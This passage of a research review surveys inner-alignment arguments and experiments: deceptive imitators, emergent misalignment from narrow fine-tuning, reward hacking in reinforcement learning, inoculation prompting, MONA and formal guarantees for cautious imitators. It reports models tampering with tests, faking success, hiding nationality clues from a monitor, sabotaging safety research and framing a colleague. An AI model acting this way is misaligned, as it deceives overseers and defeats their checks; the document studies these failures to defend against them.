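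This threat is much clearer for an ideal predictor than for a neural network. Gradient descent adjusts one set of parameters instead of running every short program, and no practical network could simulate a universe until life evolves in it. In practice, the agents would have to come from a process that takes less computation. They could come from a language model's predictions of people, since some of those people would try to escape if they believed they were in a simulation. Byrnes has considered this possibility and is mildly optimistic that developers could deal with it.

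### A deceptive imitator

Hubinger and colleagues mainly discussed reinforcement learners, but the argument has an analogue for imitation. An imitation learner might calculate what a human would do and output that, or a subagent with its own goal might control the output. The subagent might know that it is running on a computer on Earth, that its outputs in training affect its parameters, and that its outputs after training affect the world. It would then imitate the human during training, to protect its parameters, and pursue its own goal later. The training data can't distinguish the two designs.

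Cohen and Hutter make the fair objection that examples involving one kind of algorithm don't establish a claim about another. Hubinger maintains that the argument applies to any kind of machine learning.

Their first substantive reply concerns the subagent's beliefs. To be useful, the subagent only needs to know what its choices do within the current calculation, which ends when the network outputs its prediction. It has never observed an effect beyond that point. It also doesn't need a view about which part of the world it is, and existing planning programs work without one.

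However, Hubinger and colleagues describe another way a learner could get this information. A system that forecasts technology share prices, for example, may receive data about AI, including systems like itself. An imitator trained on human writing will encounter text about gradient descent and about what companies do with finished models. It might never apply this knowledge to itself, but it has the facts on which the subagent could base its beliefs.

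Cohen and Hutter also reply that the subagent couldn't protect its parameters. During training, its only useful job is to approve the imitation, which they note takes no intelligence. They expect training to replace it with a constant "yes" and use the parameters for something more useful.

A simplified calculation supports part of this. Let the network give the human's action the probability

sh + (1 − s)g,

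where h is the probability from the imitation, g is the one from the subagent's own plan, and s is how far the subagent defers to the imitation. The gradient of the log loss with respect to g is

−(1 − s)/(sh + (1 − s)g).

If h is 0.5 and s is 0.999999, the gradient is about −0.000002. The subagent can't defend the parameters that produce its plan, but the loss produces almost no gradient to change them.

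Something else would have to erode them. *Weight decay*, a common training setting, shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. If it shrinks an unused parameter by 0.01% a step, less than 1% of the parameter's original value remains after 50,000 steps. Other calculations may also take over the unused parameters. Cohen and Hutter compare this to a network that learns to identify the subjects of pictures and the artists behind audio recordings, then trains only on pictures. It gradually loses the ability to identify the artists.

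They acknowledge that this reply depends on the architecture. If the network uses the same parameters in several places, the subagent may share parameters with the machinery that does the imitating. They expect training to gradually remove this overlap. But a network that imitates people who plan needs some planning machinery, and it uses that machinery whenever it predicts a human plan. Only the subagent's own goal goes unused, and a goal may need far fewer parameters than a planner.

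### The three other objections

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in 2008 that very good prediction requires choosing what to think about, that these choices need a goal, and that most goals are easier to achieve with control of the world. Cohen and Hutter answer that the part of the predictor that makes these choices can use a model in which they affect only the calculation in progress. This model accounts for everything that part has observed. A model of its effects on Earth would also have to describe how each possible choice changes the state of a particular computer, which adds complexity without improving predictions.

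In 2023 Yudkowsky argued that a system that can simulate a human reasoning about how to achieve something must contain the ability to reason that way. Cohen and Hutter reply that a planning routine needs a goal, a list of available actions and a model of their effects, and produces only a plan. If an imitator simulates somebody planning to manufacture computers by sending emails, nothing sends the emails. This is a good answer for a system that only predicts text, but it is less reassuring if developers connect the output to an email account.

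In a 2022 story by the essayist Gwern Branwen, an AI comes to believe that it is the superintelligence in a tale about AI takeover, and acts as that character would. Cohen and Hutter think an imitator would hold this belief only if somebody set it up that way. Even then, they argue, it would write what a human author would write, and no human author knows how to take over the world. This argument doesn't rule out lesser crimes, which human authors may know how to commit.

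### Planning that nobody rewarded

In these replies, Cohen and Hutter repeatedly argue that nothing in a predictor's training teaches it to consider its effects on the outside world. Byrnes made a similar case for learners trained by postdiction. He distinguishes between a calculation step's effects on later steps of the same calculation, as on a sealed computer at the bottom of the ocean, and its effects on the world outside. He does not object to a postdictive learner searching among strategies for processing data. If it searches with a poor criterion, it makes bad guesses until training corrects it.

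Byrnes expects a learner to be dangerous only if it chooses steps for their effects on the outside world. He has a low-confidence hunch that training would not produce this behaviour, because the answer is already fixed. A little of the behaviour would not improve the score, so gradient descent would have no slope to follow towards more of it. He is more confident that a model with no such processing would be harmless.

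Hubinger disagreed about where the danger comes from. He expects deception mainly because a deceptive model may be simpler than the alternatives, rather than because training selects for it. Training may therefore find a deceptive model even though it scores no better than the others.

Byrnes found this plausible for a robot that runs a factory. The robot has to plan in the real world to do its job, so every successful model contains a planner. The simplest such model may combine that planner with a very simple goal, such as making its camera image white. A postdictive learner doesn't have to plan in the real world, so a model that can't plan would guess just as well and, he thought, be simpler.

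Byrnes then raised an objection to his own argument. Planning might not be a separate component, because a learner that already builds models of the world and searches over strategies may be able to plan with almost nothing added. Hubinger replied that this was basically the objection he had. Byrnes still leaned toward his original argument, without much certainty.

Hubinger and John_Maxwell had also disagreed earlier about what simplicity favours. Hubinger had argued that a simple model would use the same machinery to make predictions and to represent itself making them. John_Maxwell compared this to running a compression program on its own source code, which the program treats like any other input. Hubinger answered that the simplicity of the trained model matters here, not that of the data. Training determines nearly everything about how GPT-2, an early language model, makes predictions,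 so its parameters already contain that information.

John_Maxwell also pointed out that a network would do terribly at guessing some of its own weights if they were hidden from it. Hubinger replied that it would need to anticipate only its outputs. But a network can reuse the computation that produces its outputs only where its architecture allows. In a plain transformer with 50 layers, layer 30 can't run all 50 layers again before the model chooses its next word. A recurrent network, or a language model that reads its own earlier output, has more opportunity for reuse. Even a model that anticipates its outputs perfectly has no goal concerning them unless something else supplies one.

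### The smallest circuit

In 2018 Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit that performs a task could contain a harmful subagent. A circuit here is a network of logic gates, such as AND and OR, and its size is the number of gates. The question does not depend on which circuit gradient descent happens to find. If even the smallest circuit could be harmful, a strong preference for small circuits would not be enough to make a system safe.

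There is a simple argument that the smallest circuit for a task can't contain a subagent with goals of its own. Suppose one part of a circuit calculates the right answer, another calculates the answer a subagent would prefer, and a third tests whether the subagent can safely defect. A switch outputs the subagent's answer if the test succeeds and the right answer otherwise. If the circuit performs the task perfectly, deleting the subagent's calculation, the test and the switch leaves a smaller circuit that still gives the right answer every time, so the original was not the smallest.

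This argument assumes that one can separate the subagent from the part that finds the right answer. It also applies only to inputs that belong to the task. If detecting red takes fewer gates than detecting a door, the smallest circuit for the training mazes will head for red things.

Hubinger and colleagues went further and conjectured that the smallest circuit for a problem can't be a learned optimiser, though they called this speculative. The intuition is that a search needs extra gates to run, so a small circuit would do better with rules worked out in advance.

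But stored answers also take up space. A 10 × 10 maze has 180 places for an inner wall, which allows 2^180 mazes, far too many to list. A circuit can instead mark the squares reachable in one step, then two steps, and so on. At eight gates per square per round, 100 rounds over 100 squares need 80,000 gates. It is unclear whether this procedure counts as optimisation, and Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that optimisation has no general and precise definition.

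Hubinger returned to Christiano's question in 2019 with a construction based on tasks that require learning. Suppose the input describes an environment and the circuit has to produce a good policy for it. The smallest circuit that can do this may have to search for a policy that scores well, as engineers do now. If such searches tend to produce deceptive policies, the circuit will produce them too. The deletion argument doesn't rule this out, because the harmful policy appears only while the circuit is running.

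The construction assumes that no smaller circuit could find good policies another way, and that the search tends to find deceptive policies. The second assumption is close to what Hubinger's critics dispute, so the result suggests only that a preference for small circuits might not remove deception if ordinary training produces it.

### Measurements that could settle the disputes

Researchers could measure the quantities behind several of these disagreements, at least in small systems. Byrnes and Hubinger disagree about how much complexity planning adds to a network that already predicts. To measure this, one could train networks to predict the moves of a simple planner, find the smallest network that predicts well, and then find how many more parameters a network needs before it can also plan towards a new goal. Hubinger's view becomes much more plausible if that number is close to zero,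 but if it is large, a preference for simplicity would favour pure prediction.

Krueger's argument depends on how often a network learns the limits of the planner it imitates. An experimenter could vary how many training examples reveal a 30-day limit and then test the network on longer tasks. The idealised learner needed six examples. If a network needed a million, or never learned the limit however many it was trained on, that would be a serious problem for Cohen and Hutter.

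The argument about deceptive imitators depends on whether an unused goal fades. Researchers could train a small planner to pursue a goal, then train it only to imitate until the goal no longer affects its behaviour, and then test whether the goal can still take control. They would need to vary weight decay and the amount of parameter sharing, since Cohen and Hutter's reply is weakest where the imitator and the planner share parameters. Whether a network learns about its own training before or after its goals form would also matter, because Hubinger and colleagues expect an early understanding of training to protect a wrong goal.

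## Language models: the same architecture under different training

Some of these questions can be studied in widely used language models, because developers train one network in several stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection. Supervised fine-tuning then applies the same log loss to a smaller set of example answers. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for results, such as code that passes its tests. The architecture stays the same, so it can't by itself explain why the model's behavior changes between stages.

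### What changes along with the objective

The source of the training data changes along with the objective. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning use text that people or other models have already written. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own answers, so the data change as the model does. Researchers call the model's own answers *on-policy* data and other answers *off-policy*.

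Reinforcement learning also often involves tools and longer tasks. A coding agent may be able to edit the files that contain the tests, which a model that predicts a programmer's next line can't do. The agent may also take hundreds of steps before it receives any reward.

Exploration differs too, even when the best-scoring behaviour is the same. Suppose y is the only right answer and the model gives it probability π(y). Supervised fine-tuning on y moves the parameters in the direction ∇ log π(y). If reinforcement learning gives a reward of 1 for y and 0 for anything else, the average policy-gradient update is π(y) × ∇ log π(y), which has the same direction but is scaled down by π(y). If π(y) is one in a million, the model has to produce about a million answers before it gets a reward, whereas one demonstration has an effect immediately. Supervised data can therefore teach a model to do things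 that it would almost never have tried. Reinforcement learning mostly strengthens what the model already does sometimes, so the result depends more on how the model behaved at the start.

Much recent work comparing the two methods concerns forgetting, because supervised fine-tuning tends to damage a model's older skills more. *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) reviews several studies that attribute this to off-policy data, including one in which forgetting increased with the KL divergence from the original model. The paper proposes keeping the supervised loss but using sampling to make the training examples more like the model's own answers.

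Even correct examples can cause forgetting. Suppose "positive" and "favourable" are equally good labels for a film review, but every example says "favourable". Reinforcement learning can reward both words, while supervised fine-tuning also trains the model to copy the demonstrator's preference for "favourable". *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows that fitting such preferences can shift the boundary between right and wrong labels, though it shows this only for a simple linear model with one-word answers. According to *TMS* (2026), supervised fine-tuning has two other problems: fixed examples stop suiting the model as it changes, and a single reference answer makes the model's answers less varied.

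These papers measure lost skills rather than harmful behaviour, but they suggest that a difference between supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning can come more from the data than from the loss function.

### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Supervised fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour far outside the subject of its examples. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect the researchers called *emergent misalignment*.

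In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced this at OpenAI and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject they generated 6,000 requests, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers, using three random seeds, and tested the copies on 44 questions meant to elicit misaligned answers.

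For every subject tested, training on wrong answers caused broad misalignment and training on correct answers did not. For example, a model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for ways to make money quickly. Each comparison used the same architecture, loss and optimiser, so the difference came from the data.

The reason the damage spreads is less obvious, since none of the car-maintenance examples recommended robbery. Suppose the original model behaves like a mixture of two characters, a careful assistant with 99% of the weight and a reckless one with 1%. The careful assistant writes insecure code 5% of the time and the reckless one 90%. If the model updated these weights by Bayes' rule, each example of insecure code would multiply the odds of the reckless character by 18. After two examples, the reckless character would have 77% of the weight.

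A third character, who is reckless only about code, would fit the examples as well as the broadly reckless character does. As with the Bayesian imitator's two hypotheses, which one had more weight after training would depend only on their starting weights, so the broadly reckless character would still have more weight if it started with more.

Wang and colleagues found evidence for a similar explanation, although gradient descent doesn't literally apply Bayes' rule. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates a model's internal activity into features. One feature, which normally responded to quotations from morally dubious characters, became more active after the bad training. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. This suggests that the model had already learned such a character in pretraining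 and that fine-tuning made it more prominent.

Changing the optimiser's settings may not be enough to prevent emergent misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules but found no strong examples of a solution that fitted the narrow data equally well without the broad misalignment. The original model's internal activity on the test questions helped predict how misaligned its answers would be after training, which is further evidence that the starting model matters.

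Cleaning the training data is the obvious remedy, but it isn't clear how clean the data must be. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers in sets of 6,000 and saw mild misalignment when 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code was bad. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), training on only 5% of a set of bad advice produced about as much misalignment as training on the full set, though the bad advice wasn't mixed with correct answers. Removing the examples that a safety classifier rated most harmful made no significant difference.

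Data can also pass on misalignment without containing any harmful content. Earlier studies found that a model trained on number sequences from a misaligned *teacher* model could become misaligned itself. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, compared three ways of learning from such a teacher on harmless prompts:

- supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's answers
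- matching the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word in those answers
- letting the student write its own answers, while the teacher only reports how likely it finds each word

The student became misaligned in all three cases. The effect was about as strong when the student wrote its own answers as when it matched the teacher's full probabilities, but weaker with supervised fine-tuning. On-policy data may reduce forgetting, but they don't protect a student from a bad teacher. Exact imitation of this teacher was an unsafe objective, even if the individual answers looked harmless.

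Askin and colleagues also varied the subject of the bad examples (medicine, finance or sport) separately from the task (giving advice, tutoring, criticising or summarising). Emergent misalignment spread more strongly to other subjects within the same task than to other tasks. A safety test that asks only for advice could therefore miss or exaggerate problems in summaries. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) found, across eight models and 13 datasets, that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways.

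The misalignment is at least easy to reduce. Wang and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on secure code for 35 steps, with four examples per step, and its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice instead reduced it to 0.5%. But *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can leave misalignment that appears only when the context contains particular triggers, so a low score on ordinary questions doesn't prove that the misalignment is gone.

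### Models that learn to cheat

Reinforcement learning can also cause emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded incorrect answers about health, law, car maintenance or code. The model became misaligned on unrelated questions, although the grader only scored its answers and gave it no bad examples to copy. Versions without safety training became substantially more misaligned, but supervised fine-tuning didn't produce this difference. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning depends more on a model's initial behavior than supervised fine-tuning does.

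That grader was designed to reward bad answers. A more realistic danger is a reward meant to encourage good work that has a loophole. Wang and colleagues compared two copies of a model in the o3-mini family that had trained on the same programming tasks. The copy trained with a weak grader, which didn't detect when the model changed the tests, eventually tried to cheat about 80% of the time. The copy trained with a stricter grader almost never did. Both scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but the cheating copy was more likely to claim results from tools it didn't have and to sabotage safety checks. The grader explains the difference, since the model and the tasks were the same.

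In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported much broader effects in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Their models learned to exploit loopholes in coding tasks from Anthropic's real training. The models then sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to be aligned in tests unrelated to the loopholes.

At the UK AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom tried to reproduce this with four models that anyone can download (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, 2026). They trained the models on programming problems with three loopholes, and their control runs used the same training with the loopholes closed. In one setting the prompt described the loopholes, and in another the models had learned about them from synthetic documents, such as invented news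 articles and blog posts.

Most runs learned to cheat, but misalignment was inconsistent. One test gave the model a chance to frame a colleague for misconduct so that the company would expand its AI programme. After training on the synthetic documents, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model did this 65% of the time with one random seed and 39% with another, although both runs had the same architecture, optimiser, data source and reward. The control model also became slightly more misaligned, so cheating may not explain the whole effect.

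*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) found a clearer pattern in Llama-3.3-70B, where misalignment rose only in the runs that learned to cheat.

Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, got a different result with Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b. They used a wide range of coding tasks and gave the models no advance information about the loopholes. Both models learned to cheat, but they scored about zero on nearly all of the Anthropic team's misalignment tests. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning and learned to replace the program that runs commands with a dummy that always reported success.

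| Study | Models | How they learned about the loopholes | Behaviour outside the training tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Claude | Prompts or synthetic documents | Strong, consistent misalignment |
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS | Prompts or synthetic documents | Some misalignment, varying between models and runs |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama-3.3-70B | Prompts | A clear rise in misalignment |
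| Wang and colleagues | o3-mini family | Reinforcement learning | More deception and sabotage, but 0% on the main test |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b | Reinforcement learning | Almost no broad misalignment |

Misalignment was weakest where the models found the loopholes themselves, but the models, tasks and tests also varied, so the table can't show that this was the reason. A commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's post mentioned several failed, unpublished attempts to produce emergent misalignment this way, so it may happen less often than published results suggest.

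Kimi and GPT-OSS both developed emergent misalignment when Yudelson and Ivanov used supervised fine-tuning in the manner of Betley and colleagues, so neither model was immune to it. But this isn't a fair comparison of supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, because the supervised examples differed from the cheating that the models had discovered. A better test would use supervised fine-tuning to train fresh copies of the models on transcripts from the reinforcement learning runs.

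According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face were mainly trying to understand how their test calculated scores. The incident can't show which part of the agents' training was responsible, because there was no comparison group of agents trained differently.

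### Giving permission in the prompt

The Anthropic team found that telling the model in its training prompt that exploiting loopholes was acceptable could prevent cheating from spreading into broader misalignment, although the model still cheated. Researchers call this technique *inoculation prompting*.

Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect with 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran, or by recognising the test inputs and returning the expected outputs. They ran each condition five times and measured misalignment by averaging ten scores from simulated conversations and workplace scenarios. Without inoculation, the cheating models scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Models trained with inoculation also cheated, but they scored close to models that had never learned to cheat.

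Both conditions used the same model, optimiser, problems and reward, so the difference in results came from the prompt. The same reward can therefore produce different dispositions, depending on the context in which the model receives it.

The example of the two characters suggests why. Suppose the careful assistant cheats 2% of the time without permission, and the reckless one 60%. Each time the model cheats without permission, the odds of the reckless character over the careful one rise by a factor of 30. But if the prompt allows cheating, the careful assistant might also cheat 60% of the time, and then cheating wouldn't change the odds.

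Another possibility is that the model learns to behave badly only when the inoculation prompt is present. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two smaller models cheated almost every time with an inoculation prompt and almost never without it. This is useful if the prompt never appears after training, but a user might write something similar and trigger the cheating. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results*, re-examined seven earlier experiments because of this concern.

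The method also doesn't work everywhere. Golechha and colleagues saw no measurable benefit, though they agreed with a commenter that their low misalignment rates and wide error bars made the result hard to interpret. In a separate study, Anthropic researchers found that longer training sometimes weakened the effect. *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* (Jose, 2026) suggests that more complex traits may need more detailed prompts.

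Jose and Stastny tested whether they could give a model the same permission in advance, without changing the later training prompts. They trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws in tests. The model's answers then favoured reward hacking, even when challenged. But once it learned to reward hack, it became more misaligned than the models that weren't trained on the documents, with scores from 0.37 to 0.55.

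Documents could still influence what the model learned from cheating. When Jose and Stastny used another set of documents to link reward hacking with judging actions by their consequences, a model that learned to cheat also began to reason that way about ethics. They suggest that documents can create a new association more easily than break an old one. They tested this on only one model and one set of problems, but the result is a reason not to judge a safety measure by the opinions a model expresses.

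### Limiting how far ahead the reward reaches

An agent can cheat over several steps by taking an early action that makes a later reward easier to earn. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested a method that removes the incentive for this, called *myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval* (MONA). The agent gets credit only for the reward at the present step. As in the experiments by Uesato and colleagues, that reward can include approval for an action's expected consequences, so the agent can still learn to make plans that the overseer understands.

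In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google, assessed invented loan applications. It first had to summarise each application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The applicant's cash flow predicted the "correct" decision 70% of the time, while nationality always predicted it.

If a correct decision earns a reward of 1, a hidden clue in the summary can raise the expected reward at the next step from 0.7 to 1. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the summary with the extra 0.3, but MONA doesn't.

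Across five random seeds, the models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to hide such clues. In one example, the summary for an English applicant was more negative than the one for a Welsh applicant with the same finances. Changing only the nationalities sharply reduced these models' accuracy. The MONA models' decisions were about as good as possible without using nationality, and the change didn't affect them.

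In another experiment, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but very simple tests that its later code could easily pass. It earned more reward than with MONA but did worse on separate, high-quality tests. The result held across ten seeds, but the researchers had initially told the model to be a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

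Both methods used the same architecture and scored each step in the same way, but they had different objectives. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the sum of the scores, while MONA maximises each score separately. The comparison supports Cohen and Hutter's view that long-term planning is a particular source of danger, but the language model experiments had only two steps. In a simple grid world with longer tasks, agents with a longer horizon learned to block a camera so they could collect a reward twice, while fully myopic agents did not.

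An accident in the loan experiment showed how much the original model's tendencies matter. The researchers once reversed the monitor's score by mistake, so it rewarded mentions of nationality. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning still hid the information, probably because it already tended not to mention nationality and so rarely received the reward.

A short horizon also isn't enough if the approval depends on what happens next. When Farquhar and colleagues scored each summary by letting a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision, the hidden clues returned. A summary with a clue led to a better decision, so it immediately received a higher score. The overseer has to judge whether a plan looks sensible without observing its results.

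MONA can't prevent cheating within a single step, such as code that detects each test and returns the expected answer. It also rules out some good strategies that people don't understand. For example, the Go program AlphaGo once played a move that baffled experts but proved brilliant, and an overseer would probably not have approved it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advised against using MONA for the systems of early 2025. They developed it for more capable systems, which may cheat in ways people can no longer notice.

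## What has been proved, and on what assumptions

Experiments on one model may not predict how the next one will behave, so some researchers look for mathematical guarantees instead. The most familiar one comes from testing the finished model and requires no theory of how training works.

### What a clean test record guarantees

Suppose a model fails each test independently with probability p. The chance that it passes N tests in a row is (1 − p)^N, which is close to e^(−pN) when p is small. That chance drops to 5% when pN reaches −ln 0.05, or about 3. A developer who sees no failures in N tests can therefore say with 95% confidence that

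p ≤ 3/N.

A million tests without a failure give an upper bound on the failure rate of three in a million. If people then use the model a billion times, that bound still allows about 3,000 failures. The developer would need a billion tests without a failure to lower the bound to three failures in a billion uses.

The bound holds for any objective, architecture or optimiser, but it assumes that people will use the model on the same kinds of input as in the tests. This is usually the first assumption to fail. The CoinRun agent could have passed a million tests with the coin at the right-hand end of the level, and the bound would still not have covered levels with the coin elsewhere.

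Choosing among models also weakens the evidence. Suppose a developer trains 100 models that each have a true failure rate of 3/N, and releases one that passes N tests. About five will pass by luck, even though none is better than the rest. Testing the chosen model again on fresh inputs solves this problem.

### Asking for help when plausible models disagree

One way to cope with unfamiliar situations is to keep learning after release. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe an imitator that does this and hands control back to the demonstrator when it is unsure. It keeps a list of models of the demonstrator, weighted by their prior plausibility and their fit to her past choices. At each step:

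1. It ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and those above it.
2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any of these models gives.
3. It takes each action with that lowest probability. If the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the imitator uses the remaining probability, θ, to ask the demonstrator to choose.

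An experiment tested the method on an invented travel agent who chooses restaurant features for three fussy clients. The imitator started with about half a million models of her. After 1,000 steps in one run, the models it still treated as plausible gave one combination of features probabilities from 0.11 to 0.44, so the imitator chose that combination with the lowest probability, 0.11. Clients quit if the recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, most of which needed no recommendation, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times per run and no client quit.

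The safety argument is short. If the correct model is among those the imitator takes seriously, the lowest probability for an action can't be higher than the correct one. The imitator therefore never chooses an action itself with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. Asking for help can add at most θ times her probability, so the total is at most 1 + θ times what it would be if she always chose. If θ stays below a fixed value for t steps, then

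P(event with the imitator) ≤ (1 + θ)^t × P(event with the demonstrator).

With θ = 0.1, the factor for 100 steps is about 14,000, which could raise the chance of an accident from one in a billion to one in 73,000. With θ = 0.001, the factor is only 1.1. The guarantee therefore depends on requests for help becoming rare.

Cohen and colleagues prove that they do. If A is the number of possible actions and w is the correct model's prior weight, the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

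A × α^(−3) × (24/w + 12).

The imitator asks the demonstrator less and less often, though it may never stop entirely. Another theorem shows that, over any fixed number of steps, an event that is extremely unlikely when the demonstrator acts is also unlikely when the imitator acts.

However, the algorithm worked much better in the travel example than these theorems guarantee. The example has 17 possible actions and an α of 10^(−14). If all the models start with equal weight, the bound on the sum is about 2 × 10^50, but the imitator asked for help fewer than 500 times. Even for a single step, the further theorem is informative only about events whose probability under the demonstrator is below roughly e^(−6 × 10^16).

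The theorems also assume that the world responds the same way whoever chose an action, that α is well below the correct model's prior weight, and that the demonstrator is always available. The assumption that the list contains an exactly correct model of the demonstrator is the most likely to fail first, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that meeting it is infeasible in many settings.

### How many questions, and how many models

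Cohen also presented the result in a 2021 post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, where Paul Christiano raised a concern about how many questions the imitator would have to ask. A simplified version of his example has N equally plausible models, one of them correct. Each wrong model makes one catastrophic mistake, each on a different decision. The imitator can rule out only one wrong model at a time, so it has to ask about nearly all of the decisions. The number of questions therefore grows in proportion to 1/w, and w could be extremely small for a realistic model of a person.

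Cohen thought most wrong models would fail much sooner. If each observation rules out half of the remaining models, 20 observations reduce a million models to one. The algorithm needs many questions only when the surviving wrong models are all competent enough to wait for a good moment to betray the user. The number of questions then depends on the weight of these treacherous models relative to the correct one.

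Christiano replied that this ratio could be huge. If a treacherous model takes 100 fewer bits to describe than the correct one, the ratio is about 2^100, or 10^30. He wouldn't be surprised by a 100-bit gap between models a trillion bits long. Cohen expected the treacherous model to be longer, because it has to work out the right answer and also decide when to betray. Christiano answered that a whole program can be shorter than one of its parts, since a short program may generate a long one and then run it. He also pointed out that if Cohen were right, one could use the simplest model and wouldn't need the algorithm.

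Vanessa Kosoy sketched a version that needs fewer questions. Suppose treacherous models have a total prior weight of at most ε and the correct model has at least δ. If the imitator asks only when treacherous models could have changed the outcome of the vote, it needs roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ questions. Christiano accepted this for demonstrators who always act the same way in the same situation, but thought ε/δ might well be 2^100 or more.

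He also objected that efficient learning methods probably run one model most of the time, so having to run ε/δ models could multiply the computation needed for each action by that number. He added that if many systems used this method, they might all stop to wait for help at the same time.

*Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021) mentions a less demanding approximation: train 100 networks from different starting points and act only when they all agree. If at least one of them is harmless and as accurate as the others, a treacherous network can block an action but can't choose one. But networks trained on the same data may share the same mistake. For example, a hundred CoinRun agents trained on the original levels would probably agree to run past the coin.

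### Staying close to an imitator

In the Mixtral experiment described earlier, the agent that learned to say nothing had stayed formally close to its imitator. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows how this can happen. If π₀(y) is the imitator's probability for answer y, R(y) is the reward and β is the strength of the KL penalty, then, as *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives, the best policy gives y a probability proportional to

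π₀(y) × e^(R(y)/β).

Suppose a harmful answer earns 1, ordinary answers earn 0.5 and β is 0.02. The exponential factor then multiplies the odds of the harmful answer by e^25, or about 72 billion. If π₀ is the true demonstrator, who never gives the harmful answer, the probability of that answer stays at zero. But if π₀ is a learned imitator that gives it once in a million times, its odds rise to about 72,000 to 1.

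Cohen and colleagues prove a more general result for an ideal Bayesian imitator. Once something unprecedented happens, there is a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward and whose KL divergence from the imitator, in bits, is at most about

d + K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ).

K of something is the length of the shortest program that calculates or recognises it. U is the reward to maximise and E is the unprecedented event. The last term covers a numerical input to the search for a plan. This input is the target reward, v, multiplied by ξ, the imitator's probability for everything that has happened so far. The constant d covers the code for the search.

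The proof generalises the earlier example of the demonstrator who follows a different rule once she controls a power grid. It pairs each model on the imitator's list with a slightly longer program that copies the model until E happens and then searches for a plan with a high reward. If the extra code takes 50 bits, an agent can follow the plan for any length of time while diverging from the imitator by at most 50 bits in total.

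The amount of training data doesn't appear in the bound. More data helps only by raising the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't yet occurred. Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, so developers who collect more data can't safely relax the penalty by much.

In the Mixtral experiment, the researchers also tried longer conversations without raising the total KL limit, so the average divergence per word fell. Silence was still about as common with a limit of 10, and became more common with a limit of 20. They advise developers to watch the total divergence instead of the average per word.

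The theorem may not apply to real networks, because they can't run such vast searches. The researchers also acknowledge that the experiment didn't test whether near-optimal plans are simple in general.

Their alternative is to keep the agent close to the cautious imitator that asks for help. As long as the correct model is among those it takes seriously, this imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does, so

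KL(agent ‖ cautious imitator) ≥ KL(agent ‖ demonstrator).

Any limit on the first divergence therefore also limits the second. If the demonstrator would never do something, an agent within the limit can't do it either. The proof is one line long, but it needs the same assumptions as the 2021 theorems. It also requires a practical version of the cautious imitator, which nobody has. A group of separately trained networks might approximate it, but the researchers hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers all the relevant possibilities.

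### A reward maximiser with something to lose

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) try to make the reward maximiser itself more cautious. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes a very bad reward of −L is also possible. After a long run of high rewards, it becomes wary of new schemes that might lead to −L.

Suppose familiar behaviour earns 0.9 and a new scheme would earn 1 if it worked. With L = 1,000, the agent prefers the scheme only if it estimates the chance of disaster at below about one in 10,000. If the agent predicts a value below a fixed threshold, a safe mentor takes over.

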